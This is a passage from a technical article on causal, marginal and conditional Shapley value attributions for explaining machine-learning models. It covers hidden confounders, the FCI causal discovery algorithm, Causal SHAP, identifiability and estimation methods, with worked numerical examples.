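| Applicant | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Woman, bad credit | 0% |
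| Woman, good credit | 18% |
| Man, bad credit | 4.5% |
| Man, good credit | 90% |

Gender and credit are independent, each value is equally common, and the average chance of approval is 28.1%. For a woman with bad credit, the attributions are −10.7 percentage points for gender and −17.4 for credit. These figures are the same under the marginal, conditional and causal rules, because neither feature influences the other.

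The paper then adds a third input to the model, whether the applicant failed a credit check. The check is an intermediate step in the bank's decision, and the bank treats everyone as before. Gender affects who is checked and credit affects who fails, so both features now cause another of the model's inputs, and the causal and marginal attributions are no longer guaranteed to be equal. The marginal rule can also generate impossible inputs, such as an applicant with good credit who failed the check.

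Parafita and colleagues prove that a feature's causal share is zero if the feature has no directed path to the outcome. When the outcome is the model's output, this applies to features that the model ignores and that influence nothing the model uses. Marginal values are zero for every feature the model ignores. Under the condition above, no ignored feature influences a used one, so the causal and marginal attributions are both zero for every ignored feature.

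### Additive models

For a particular model, the condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose that the model adds up separate functions of its features, $f(x) = \sum_j h_j(x_j)$. The difference between the causal and marginal values of a coalition is then

$$\sum_{j \notin S} \bigl(\mathbb{E}[h_j(X_j) \mid do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[h_j(X_j)]\bigr).$$

The causal and marginal value functions are equal if setting the fixed features never changes the mean of $h_j(X_j)$ for any left-out feature $j$, even if it changes the rest of the distribution. Both rules then give feature $j$ the attribution $h_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[h_j(X_j)]$.

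For a linear model, only the means of the features need to stay fixed. Let $X_1$ be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let $X_2 = X_1W$, where $W$ is an independent standard normal variable. Setting $X_1$ to 2 instead of 1 doubles the standard deviation of $X_2$ but leaves its mean at 0. $X_1$ causes $X_2$, but the two are uncorrelated. The table compares three models that do not use $X_1$, at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$.

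| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | Causal $v(\{1\})$ | Marginal shares | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| $x_2^2$ | 2.5 | 4 | (0, 6.5) | (0.75, 5.75) |
| 1 if $x_2 > 2$, otherwise 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | (0, 0.91) | (0.03, 0.88) |

In the model $x_2^2$, the average output is the variance of $X_2$, which is 2.5 over all cases and 4 after someone sets $X_1$ to 2. The threshold model's average output also depends on the spread of $X_2$, because wider variation puts more cases above 2. Only the linear model gives equal causal and marginal attributions. An analyst who found no correlations in the correlation matrix could safely treat the two attributions as equal for the linear model, but not for a decision tree, which is built from thresholds.

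Whether causal and marginal values agree can depend on the scale of the explanation. A logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability, so the values can agree for the log-odds and differ for the probability. Interactions between features add further requirements. For example, if a model multiplies two features, their covariance must also stay the same when both are left out.

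Marginal and conditional value functions can agree for a particular model even when the features are dependent. In the table's linear example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are dependent, but observing $X_1$ doesn't change the mean of $X_2$, so the two value functions agree for $f = x_2$. Sarpong and Commey write that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent, which is correct if it means agreement for every possible model.

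### Equal Shapley values from unequal value functions

Heskes and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley values agree although the value functions do not. The model is the XOR of two binary features, which outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two match with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\epsilon)$, so $\epsilon$ measures how strongly they depend on each other.

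When $\epsilon = 0.5$, the features match three quarters of the time, so the average output is 0.25. The output for the case (0, 0) is 0, so the attributions of the two features sum to −0.25.

| Source of the dependence | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.125, −0.125) |
| Mutual interaction | 0.25 | 0.25 | (−0.125, −0.125) |
| Chain, $X_1 \to X_2$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | (−0.25, 0) |

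The values for the common cause are the marginal ones. Setting $X_1$ to 0 leaves $X_2$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is 0.5. Under mutual interaction, $X_2$ responds and matches $X_1$ three quarters of the time, which lowers the expected output to 0.25. The shares are nevertheless the same, because with two features

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

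The shares depend on $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ only through their difference. Mutual interaction lowers both values by the same amount, so the shares stay the same. In the chain, influence runs one way, so only $v(\{1\})$ falls and the shares change.

Equal shares can come from quite different mechanisms. When we split the shares into direct and indirect effects, the whole −0.125 is a direct effect under the common cause. Under mutual interaction, each feature has an average direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −0.125. We therefore need the coalition values or this split, not just the totals, to tell whether changing one feature would alter the other.

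The agreement in the XOR example holds at all four possible inputs. In other models, it may hold only for particular cases. For a linear model of two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, Rozenfeld gives the conditional share of the first feature as

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

The first term is the marginal share. The second is zero whenever $\beta_2x_1 = \beta_1x_2$, for example when the two coefficients are equal and the two feature values are equal. If the features interact and have reached equilibrium, conditional values are causal, so the causal and marginal shares agree when this equation holds but not in general. When both coefficients are 1 and the input is (1, −1), the shares differ by $\rho$. Agreement in one or two cases is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are interchangeable.

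The XOR example also shows that the causal and marginal shares get closer as causal influence weakens. For the chain, the causal shares at (0, 0) are $-\tfrac{1}{4}$ for $X_1$ and $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}$ for $X_2$. The marginal share of each feature is $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}$, so each causal share differs from the marginal one by $\epsilon/4$. This difference is proportional to the strength of the influence and is zero when $\epsilon = 0$.

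Asymmetric Shapley values jump at zero causal strength, as in the bike example with an unnecessary arrow. For the chain, they are 0 and $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which approach (0, −1/2) as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, but without the arrow they are (−1/4, −1/4). Heskes and colleagues confirmed the pattern with neural networks trained on samples of 100 data points, repeating the experiment 100 times for each causal strength. At zero strength, the two features' asymmetric shares still differed, while their symmetric causal shares became equal.

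When features influence each other only weakly, the choice between causal and marginal values can be unimportant. Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. Their causal order placed age, gender, education and a genetic risk factor before amyloid beta, and amyloid beta before two other biological markers. The condition for exact equality fails here because the genetic factor influences amyloid beta. But they found the marginal and causal values quite similar, which they showed in plots without reporting the size of the gap. They attributed the similarity to relatively weak dependence among the features.

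If the causal and marginal values of every coalition differ by at most $\delta$, each feature's share differs by at most $2\delta$, because each contribution is the difference between two coalition values. This bound does not account for a strong influence that is rare in the data, so an analyst should check the coalitions for the case being explained.

### A common cause among the inputs

A common cause produces equality only if it is not itself one of the features. Suppose that $Z$ has a mean of zero and that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each equal $Z$ plus independent noise, also with a mean of zero. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, and in the case to explain, $Z$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ all equal 1. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0. If $Z$ is one of the features, the coalition values are:

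| Features fixed at 1 | Marginal $v$ | Causal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $Z$ | 0 | 2 |
| $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $Z$ and one of $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

Setting $Z$ to 1 raises the means of both $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 1, so the causal value of $Z$ is 2. The marginal rule leaves both means at 0. Averaged over the six orders, the shares for $(Z, X_1, X_2)$ are (0, 1, 1) under the marginal rule and (1, 1/2, 1/2) under the causal rule. This example violates the condition because $Z$, which the model does not use, causes two features that it does use.

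If we remove $Z$ from the list of features, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ remain, and setting one has no effect on the other. The causal shares become (1, 1), the same as the marginal ones. The model, the data and the causal graph have not changed. The causal share of 1 that belonged to $Z$ is now split equally between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the attribution no longer includes interventions on $Z$.

Either list of features is acceptable. A user who can act on $Z$, or wants to know how much it matters, should include it and use causal values. Someone interested only in separate changes to $X_1$ and $X_2$ can leave it out. Users have this choice because the model does not use $Z$. If the model were $f = x_1 + x_2 + z$, it would need $Z$ to make its prediction, and the shares would be (1, 1, 1) under the marginal rule and (2, 1/2, 1/2) under the causal rule.

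In this example, a user who knows that the features share a common cause could easily misapply Theorem 1 by putting all three in one component and labelling it as confounding. That label refers to a cause outside the list of features, but the common cause here is $Z$, which is in the list. By the first corollary, the mistake would produce the marginal shares, (0, 1, 1). $Z$ belongs in its own component, ahead of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The label for $X_1$ and $X_2$ then makes no difference, because $Z$ explains all of their dependence.

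### A hidden cause and a direct influence together

Theorem 1 does not apply if a hidden cause affects two features and one of them also influences the other. To see how far off the standard methods can be, let $Z$ and $E_1$ be independent standard normal variables, with $Z$ unobserved, and let

$$X_1 = Z + E_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.5X_1 + cZ + E_2,$$

where $E_2$ is independent normal noise with a mean of zero. The number $c$ determines how strongly, and in which direction, the hidden cause affects $X_2$. The model is $f = x_2$ and the case to explain has $x_1 = 2$. As in the earlier examples where the model ignores $X_1$ and the average prediction is 0, the share of $X_1$ is half of $v(\{1\})$.

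Setting $X_1$ to 2 raises the mean of $X_2$ by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and does not change $Z$, so the causal share is 0.5 for any $c$. *Observing* that $X_1$ is 2 also provides information about $Z$. Half of the variance of $X_1$ comes from $Z$, so the expected value of $Z$ is 1, and the mean of $X_2$ is $1 + c$. The conditional share is therefore $(1 + c)/2$. The marginal share is always 0.

| $c$ | Marginal share of $X_1$ | Causal share of $X_1$ | Conditional share of $X_1$ |
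|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With $c = 0.6$, the marginal rule omits the influence of $X_1$ and the conditional rule overstates it. Conditional values are closer to the causal ones when $c$ is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, marginal values are closer, and when $c$ is below −1, the conditional share has the wrong sign.

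The most troublesome case is $c = -1$. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is $1 + c$, is then zero, and because the variables are jointly normal, the two features are independent. Something like this could happen if $X_1$ is the dose of a drug, $X_2$ is a measure of health and $Z$ is the severity of an illness. Sicker patients get larger doses, the drug improves their health and the illness worsens it. If the two effects cancel exactly, dose and health are unrelated in the records, yet giving someone a larger dose would still improve their health.

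Marginal and conditional values agree here, as they always do for independent features, but neither includes the causal share of 0.5. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation is enough to make a strong influence look weak. A low correlation, or a close match between marginal and conditional values, therefore does not alone justify interpreting either kind of value causally.

No choice of order and label in Theorem 1 fixes the problem. With $c = 0.6$, putting both features in one confounded component gives a share of 0. Placing $X_1$ before $X_2$, or labelling their shared component as mutual interaction, gives a share of 0.8. These are the only two answers the theorem can give, because it assigns the whole dependence to a single source.

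With a full causal graph, one can at least check whether the data determine the answer. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove that the causal values of all coalitions can be computed from the observed distribution, without assumptions about the form of the relationships, if and only if the causal value of each single feature can be. For ten features, that means checking ten interventions instead of more than a thousand coalitions. In the example above, $X_1$ fails the check while $Z$ is unobserved, because a stronger direct influence combined with a weaker hidden cause would produce the same data. Estimating the share of 0.5 would require measuring $Z$, running an experiment or using other information from outside the two columns.

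## Finding out where a dependence comes from

The four causal models of two features produced identical data, and the same can happen with any joint distribution of two features. We can write any such distribution as $P(x_1)P(x_2 \mid x_1)$, which a chain would produce, or as $P(x_2)P(x_1 \mid x_2)$, which a fork would produce. A hidden variable that determines both features can also produce it, and in most cases selection from a population in which the features are independent can too.

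Some methods infer the direction of influence by assuming that the relationship has a particular form. If one feature influences the other linearly and the noise is not normally distributed, a regression in the wrong direction leaves residuals that depend on the predictor. The basic version of this approach assumes that the features have no hidden common cause, but the analyst usually wants to find out whether they have one.

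### Evidence from outside the two columns

Time order can rule out one direction of influence between two features, because a later event does not influence an earlier one, but it cannot rule out a hidden cause that came before both. The order of the events matters more than the order of the records, since a doctor may diagnose sleep apnoea years after it began.

Subject knowledge often shows that one feature cannot influence another (the weather does not change the time of day), but people can rarely be sure that they have thought of every common cause.

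An experiment that sets $X_1$ at random estimates $P(x_2 \mid do(x_1))$ directly. A second experiment that sets $X_2$ covers the other direction.

| Setting $X_1$ changes $X_2$? | Setting $X_2$ changes $X_1$? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $X_1$ influences $X_2$ |
| No | Yes | $X_2$ influences $X_1$ |
| Yes | Yes | They influence each other |
| No | No | Common cause or earlier selection |

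The size of the effect is informative too. In the earlier mixed-source example with $c = 0.6$, the slope would be 0.8 in the records and 0.5 in an experiment. The difference shows that a hidden cause also contributes to the dependence.

A natural experiment is an event outside the analyst's control that sets a feature more or less at random. If an employment scheme gives jobs to some of a lender's existing borrowers by lottery, the lender can compare home ownership between winners and losers. To estimate how much having a job influences home ownership, the lender must also assume that winning affects home ownership only through the job.

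Experimental data help even when selection happens after the intervention. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) combines observational and experimental data to distinguish influence, hidden causes and selection in cases where all three imply the same independences.

### A causal discovery algorithm that allows hidden causes

Other variables in the dataset can also help. Suppose a beach shop has a model that predicts tomorrow's takings from today's sales of ice cream ($X_1$) and sunglasses ($X_2$). Sunshine raises both, but the shop doesn't record it. The shop does record when it discounts ice cream ($D_1$) and sunglasses ($D_2$), and it chooses these discounts independently of each other and of the weather. If a third of the variance in each product's sales comes from its discount, a third from sunshine and a third from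 random variation, the two sales figures have a correlation of 0.33.

If ice cream sales influenced sunglasses sales, discounting ice cream would affect sunglasses sales as well. The correlation between $D_1$ and $X_2$ is zero, so this influence probably doesn't exist. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), which Spirtes and colleagues introduced in 1995, applies this kind of reasoning to a whole dataset. It allows for hidden common causes and selection, and works as follows:

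1. Join every pair of variables with an edge that has a circle at each end. The shop's four variables have six edges.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables given which the two are independent. If there is one, delete the edge and record the set. The two discounts are independent, and each is independent of sales of the other product, so three edges disappear with nothing held fixed. The rest form a line: $D_1$, $X_1$, $X_2$, $D_2$.
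3. Find each variable in the middle of two edges whose outer ends are not joined. If it is not in the set recorded for the outer pair, put an arrowhead at the middle variable on both edges. $X_1$ gets two arrowheads because $D_1$ and $X_2$ are independent without holding $X_1$ fixed. Holding it fixed would make them dependent, with a correlation of −0.25, because strong ice cream sales without a discount suggest a sunny day. $X_2$ gets two arrowheads for the same reason.
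4. Run further tests to remove edges that hidden causes may have left by mistake, then apply more rules to fill in the remaining marks. Nothing changes here.

The output is

$$D_1 \circ\!\!\rightarrow X_1 \leftrightarrow X_2 \leftarrow\!\!\circ\, D_2.$$

This kind of graph is called a partial ancestral graph. According to *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023), each end of an edge has a tail, an arrowhead or a circle, which gives six types of edge. Tails and arrowheads mean the same as in maximal ancestral graphs, where a tail can reflect an influence on selection instead of on the other variable. A circle means that some graphs compatible with the data have a tail there and others an arrowhead, according to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023).

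| Edge | Can setting $A$ change $B$? | Can setting $B$ change $A$? |
|---|---|---|
| $A \leftrightarrow B$ | No | No |
| $A \rightarrow B$ | Yes, if there was no selection | No |
| $A \circ\!\!\rightarrow B$ | Unknown | No |
| $A \circ\!\!-\!\!\circ\, B$ | Unknown | Unknown |
| $A - B$ or $A -\!\!\circ\, B$ | Unknown, and selection is present | Unknown |

If the model uses both features in a joined pair, their marginal values can be read causally only if the edge between them is double-headed. If it uses $A$ and ignores $B$, an arrowhead at $B$ is enough, as in the earlier fork. With more features, marginal values can be read causally if every path from one feature to a different feature that the model uses has at least one arrowhead pointing back towards the start of the path. In the shop example, this holds if the model uses only the two sales figures and the attribution covers only those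 two. It might not hold if the discounts are added to the list of features, because the circle at $D_1$ leaves open whether the discount influences ice cream sales.

A directed edge is not enough to justify conditional values either. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that each pair of variables has at most one edge, so $A \rightarrow B$ can show that $A$ influences $B$ but leave out a common cause of both.

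### What the algorithm leaves undecided

With only two correlated features, FCI returns $X_1 \circ\!\!-\!\!\circ\, X_2$, which doesn't show where the dependence comes from. Further variables help only if they have the right pattern of independences. We can change the example in two ways. In the first, the weather no longer matters, but the queue for ice cream passes the sunglasses stand, so ice cream sales influence sunglasses sales. In the second, both the queue and the weather matter.

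| Source of the dependence | Edge between the two sales figures | Is $D_1$ also joined to $X_2$? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | $X_1 \leftrightarrow X_2$ | No |
| Queue | $X_1 \circ\!\!\rightarrow X_2$ | No |
| Both | $X_1 \circ\!\!\rightarrow X_2$ | Yes |

When only the queue matters, the circle remains because sales might determine the discounts. The shop knows they do not, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that users can supply such knowledge by requiring or forbidding particular marks. If the shop requires an arrowhead at $X_1$ on the edge from $D_1$, FCI replaces the circle with a tail, which shows that $X_1$ influences $X_2$. When both sources are present, the same knowledge does not remove the circle, because the data would look the same if ice cream sales had no influence and the ice cream discount affected sunglasses sales in some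 other way.

These limits remain even with unlimited data. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) explains that FCI's original rules found every arrowhead that the independences determine, and that later rules added the tails and the undirected edges that indicate selection. No algorithm that uses only independences can find more. FCI also makes assumptions that can fail. It assumes there are no feedback loops, so it can never report that two variables influence each other. It also assumes faithfulness, which means the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. The earlier drug example violates this assumption because its two effects cancel exactly.

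Small samples are a more common problem. FCI tends to drop edges it should keep, and it needs many tests that hold large sets of variables fixed, according to *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (2021). A dropped edge can make marginal values look justified when they are not. Suppose sunshine affects both products and each extra unit of ice cream sales also adds 0.2 units to sunglasses sales. The correlation between $D_1$ and $X_2$ is then only 0.11, and with 100 days of records, a test at the usual 5% level misses it about four times in five. FCI then deletes the edge between them and will usually report $X_1 \leftrightarrow X_2$, although ice cream sales do influence sunglasses sales. An analyst should therefore treat a double-headed edge as evidence rather than proof, and check how large an influence the test could have missed.

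### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, automate the whole process, from finding the graph to computing the attributions:

1. The PC algorithm, a simpler relative of FCI that assumes no hidden variables, learns a graph of the features and the outcome.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. Where the data allow several graphs, it returns several possible effects, and Ng and colleagues take the mean.
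3. To estimate $v(S)$, the program draws left-out features in causal order. Features without parents come from their own distribution, and the others from a normal distribution around a linear prediction from their parents.
4. The program multiplies each feature's share by $\gamma_i = |W_i| / \sum_j |W_j|$, where $W_i$ is the feature's total estimated effect on the outcome.
5. It multiplies all the shares by a common factor so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

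The first three steps estimate causal Shapley values if the graph is right and the relationships among the features are linear with normal noise. Step 4 reweights these values, so the results are no longer causal Shapley values. For example, suppose the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the features are independent with means of zero, and the real outcome depends on them in the same way. At the input (1, 1), the marginal, conditional and causal rules all give shares of (2, 1). The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the rescaled shares are (2.4, 0.6). The shares change because the value function already includes the strength of each feature's influence, and the weights count it again.

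The final rescaling can also be unstable when the features' shares have opposite signs. At the input (1, −3.9), the causal shares are (2, −3.9), and after weighting they almost cancel. Scaling them up to the required total of −1.9 gives (−76, 74.1). If the model's first coefficient were 1.9 and the weights stayed the same, the first share would be +76. The paper proves that, before the final rescaling, a feature's share cannot fall when its contributions to the model rise, but the claim that this also holds afterwards is wrong.

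Ng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. In the first, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and increase coffee drinking, which does not affect the risk. The reference values come from applying SHAP to a set of features that excludes coffee.

| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.22 | 0.25 | not included |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
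| SHAP with independent features | 3.95 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |

The paper reports root mean squared errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 1.6357 for the next best method, but these figures are sums of squared errors over smoking and stress. The root mean squared errors are about 0.09 and 0.90, so the ranking is unchanged.

The reference is a more serious problem because it describes a model that never receives coffee as an input. If the model being explained uses coffee, setting coffee changes its output, and the causal Shapley value is generally not zero. Causal SHAP gives zero because its weights measure effects on the real outcome. A doctor may want to know about those effects, but the zero would hide a model's reliance on a misleading feature from an auditor.

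In the second dataset, diet and sleep affect cardiovascular risk through body mass index. Causal SHAP was again closest to the reference, but it gave sleep 2.24 instead of 3.64 and diet 0.24 instead of 0.55. The comparison left out body mass index, the direct cause of the risk.

Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on two medical datasets, with 368 and 22,901 cases, for which the true causes are unknown. They added features to the model in order of their attributions and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, against 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best alternatives. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.02, so these differences are negligible. Features that predict well raise the score whether or not they are causes.

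Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables to future work and suggest using FCI. This is a large gap when deciding whether marginal values are causal. If two features are correlated only because of a hidden cause, every graph PC allows for the pair has an arrow between them, so the method makes one feature respond to the other when it should not.

### When the data determine a causal value

Knowing the graph may not be enough to compute $v(S)$. A causal value is **identifiable** if every causal model that fits both the graph and the observed distribution gives the same answer. Witter and colleagues show how identifiability fails when a hidden cause $U$ affects $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ may also influence $Y$. They compare two models in which $X = U$. In the first, $Y = X - U + \text{noise}$, and in the second, $Y$ is just the noise. Both produce the same observed distribution, in which $X$ and $Y$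 are independent. Setting $X$ to 1 raises the mean of $Y$ by 1 in the first model and has no effect in the second.

The prospects are better if the influence passes through something measured. In the drug example, the severity of the illness affects both dose and health. Suppose that the dose affects health only through the level of the drug in the blood, and that severity does not affect this level except through the dose. Let

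$$\text{level} = 0.5 \times \text{dose} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{health} = \text{level} - \text{severity} + \text{noise}.$$

A regression of level on dose gives a coefficient of 0.5. A regression of health on level and dose gives level a coefficient of 1, because holding dose fixed blocks the path through severity. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the dose's effect on health, 0.5, even though nobody measured severity and the correlation between dose and health is zero.

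*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general condition that covers this case. All coalition values are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its own direct effects by a path made up only of hidden common causes. The dose shares a hidden cause with health, but its only direct effect is the blood level, which has no such link. If the dose also affected health directly, the condition would fail. The time needed to check the condition grows at most with the cube of the number of variables. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, whereas the test by Witter and colleagues for single-feature interventions is exact.

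Jung and colleagues' attributions are do-Shapley values that divide up a real outcome, such as whether customers stay with a company. They equal causal Shapley values only if that outcome is a model's output. A feature and a real outcome can share a hidden cause, but hidden causes can affect a model's output only through the model's inputs, so identifying the attributions requires fewer assumptions for a model's output than for a real outcome.

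When there are no hidden common causes, the value of a coalition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_S)] = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] \prod_{i \notin S} P(x_i \mid x_{\text{pre}(i)}),$$

where $\text{pre}(i)$ contains the features before $i$ in causal order. When no feature influences another and no hidden cause affects the outcome, the product becomes $P(x_{\bar S})$, even if hidden causes link the features. This is the marginal rule applied to the expected outcome.

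### Three estimators

Jung and colleagues give three ways to estimate these values from data. The bike example in which 80% of afternoons and 20% of mornings are dry can illustrate them, if actual hires match the forecasts on average. Average hires would then be 40 if someone made every half-day dry, and the aim is to estimate that number.

- *Inverse probability weighting* uses only the dry half-days and divides each by its probability of being dry. Dry afternoons make up 40% of all half-days and dry mornings 10%, so the estimate is 0.4 × 60/0.8 + 0.1 × 20/0.2 = 40.
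- *Outcome regression* predicts hires on a dry afternoon and on a dry morning, then averages over all half-days: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.
- *Double machine learning* (DML) starts with the regression estimate and adds the weighted average of its errors on the dry half-days.

DML has an advantage when either the weights or the regression is wrong. For example, the weights might treat mornings and afternoons as equally likely to be dry, or the regression might ignore the time of day and predict 52 for every dry half-day.

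| Estimator | Wrong weights | Wrong regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 52 | 40 |
| Outcome regression | 40 | 52 |
| DML | 40 | 40 |

When the regression is wrong, DML corrects the 52 by adding 0.4 × 8/0.8 and subtracting 0.1 × 32/0.2. If both ingredients are wrong, the answer is not guaranteed to be right.

Jung and colleagues simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 cases from three causal graphs. All three estimators performed similarly when their ingredients were accurate. When the researchers added noise to the ingredients, DML had the smallest errors, and it still converged when one ingredient was wrong. The researchers also compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). DML scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 on the three graphs, and conditional Shapley values scored −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. The comparison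 supports using the causal graph, but DML was given the correct graph, which analysts rarely have.

### Training a single causal model

These estimators need a separate formula, or estimand, for each coalition, which becomes impractical in a complicated graph with hidden causes. The "estimand-agnostic" method of Parafita and colleagues avoids this by training one model of the whole system. The model follows the known graph, gives each hidden cause an invented distribution and learns equations that reproduce the observed data. To estimate $v(S)$, the method replaces the equations for the features in $S$ with fixed values, simulates many cases and averages the output.

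The invented distribution of the hidden cause does not affect the result if $v(S)$ is identifiable, because every model that fits the graph and the data then gives the same value. Otherwise, the program still returns a number, but that number depends on arbitrary choices made in training, so the identifiability check has to come first.

Parafita and colleagues tested the method on simulated data where they knew the right answer. In their graph, $X$ influences $A$, which influences $B$, and another variable affects both $X$ and $B$, the same pattern as dose, blood level and health. They ran the experiment 30 times with this variable measured and again with it hidden, explaining 1,000 cases each time. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate attributions, and a linear model did poorly. With the variable hidden, the most flexible neural model had the smallest errors and ranked the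 features much as it had when the variable was measured. Marginal values understated the influence of $A$ and $B$.

They also save time by recognising coalitions that must have the same value. In a chain from $A$ to $B$ to the output, fixing $A$ makes no difference once $B$ is fixed. With up to 20 features, this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every sampled coalition and twice as fast as just storing repeated results. It saves no time when the model uses every feature directly.

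The method's main weakness is that it takes the graph as given. It is sensitive to mistakes in the graph and lacks DML's protection against errors in one component. Small errors in early equations can also carry through to later ones. The experiments show that the method can estimate identifiable values when the graph is right, but not how it performs when FCI or an expert has partly guessed the graph.

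### Deciding about one pair of features

For a question about interventions in the world, an analyst with two dependent features can proceed as follows:

1. If one feature is calculated from the other, or both come from the same quantity, treat them as a single feature.
2. Check which of the two the model uses. An influence on a feature that the model ignores can be disregarded, unless that feature affects another input.
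3. Ask whether either feature affected which cases entered the data. If so, decide whether the intervention comes before or after selection.
4. Try to rule out an influence on each feature that the model uses, with time order, subject knowledge, experiments or the arrowheads in FCI's output. If this succeeds, marginal values are causal.
5. If one feature influences the other, look for a hidden cause of both. If there is no plausible candidate, put the features in causal order and compute causal values. If there is one, measure it, find a measured variable that carries the whole influence, or run an experiment.
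6. If they influence each other, use the label "mutual interaction" only if the equilibrium process is a reasonable description. Other kinds of feedback need their own model.

If the source is still unknown, the analyst should report the marginal values as a description of how the model responds to its inputs, along with the causal shares under each remaining explanation. In the earlier model $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, $X_1$ received between 1.25 and 3 out of 8, and $X_2$ between 5 and 6.75, across the chain, fork, common cause and mutual interaction. $X_2$ gets the larger share in every case, so the analyst can report that ranking without knowing the source. The share of $X_1$ is much less certain, and it could fall outside this range if a hidden cause and a direct influence are both present.

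## Computing the attributions and checking the causal assumptions

Theorem 1 turns a causal order and a set of labels into distributions that a program can sample from. Heskes and colleagues use it to estimate causal Shapley values by simulation:

1. List the chain components, with causes before effects.
2. Label each component that has more than one feature as confounding or mutual interaction. A single feature needs no label.
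3. For a coalition $S$, make many copies of the case in which only the features in $S$ have values. Go through the components in order and draw values for the left-out features, given all the features in earlier components. Under mutual interaction, the draw also depends on the fixed features of the same component.
4. Run the model on the completed rows and average its output. The average is the estimate of $v(S)$.
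5. Repeat this for the other coalitions and combine the results into Shapley values.

Heskes and colleagues did this by modifying an early version of the R package shapr. The current version has the method built in, and Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, demonstrates it on the same bike-rental data. He numbers the features from 1 to 7: trend, cosine and sine of the time of year, temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity. The order and labels are those of Heskes and colleagues, with the trend first, then the season (confounding), then the weather (mutual interaction). The sampling steps for two of the coalitions are:

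| Fixed feature | First draw | Second draw | Third draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ (cosine) | $X_1$ | $X_3$ given $X_1$ | $X_4$ to $X_7$ given $X_1, X_2, X_3$ |
| $X_4$ (temperature) | $X_1$ | $X_2$ and $X_3$ given $X_1$ | $X_5$ to $X_7$ given $X_1$ to $X_4$ |

In the first row, the trend is drawn from the whole dataset because the season does not influence it. The sine is drawn given the trend but not the fixed cosine, because the season is labelled as confounding. The weather is drawn given the fixed cosine and the values drawn for the trend and the sine. Changing the season's label to mutual interaction would make the second draw $X_3$ given $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the weather's label were changed to confounding, the last draw in the second row would no longer be conditioned on $X_4$.

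In shapr, the user supplies the order in the `causal_ordering` argument and the labels in `confounding`, where TRUE means confounding and FALSE means mutual interaction. According to Olsen's help page *get_S_causal_steps* (2025), if the user supplies an order but no labels, the package computes conditional values by default. Computing causal values requires both arguments.

To get from coalition values to shares, shapr uses an extended version of KernelSHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced to avoid evaluating every coalition. As Jullum and colleagues explain, the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. They minimise

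$$\sum_{S} k(|S|)\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

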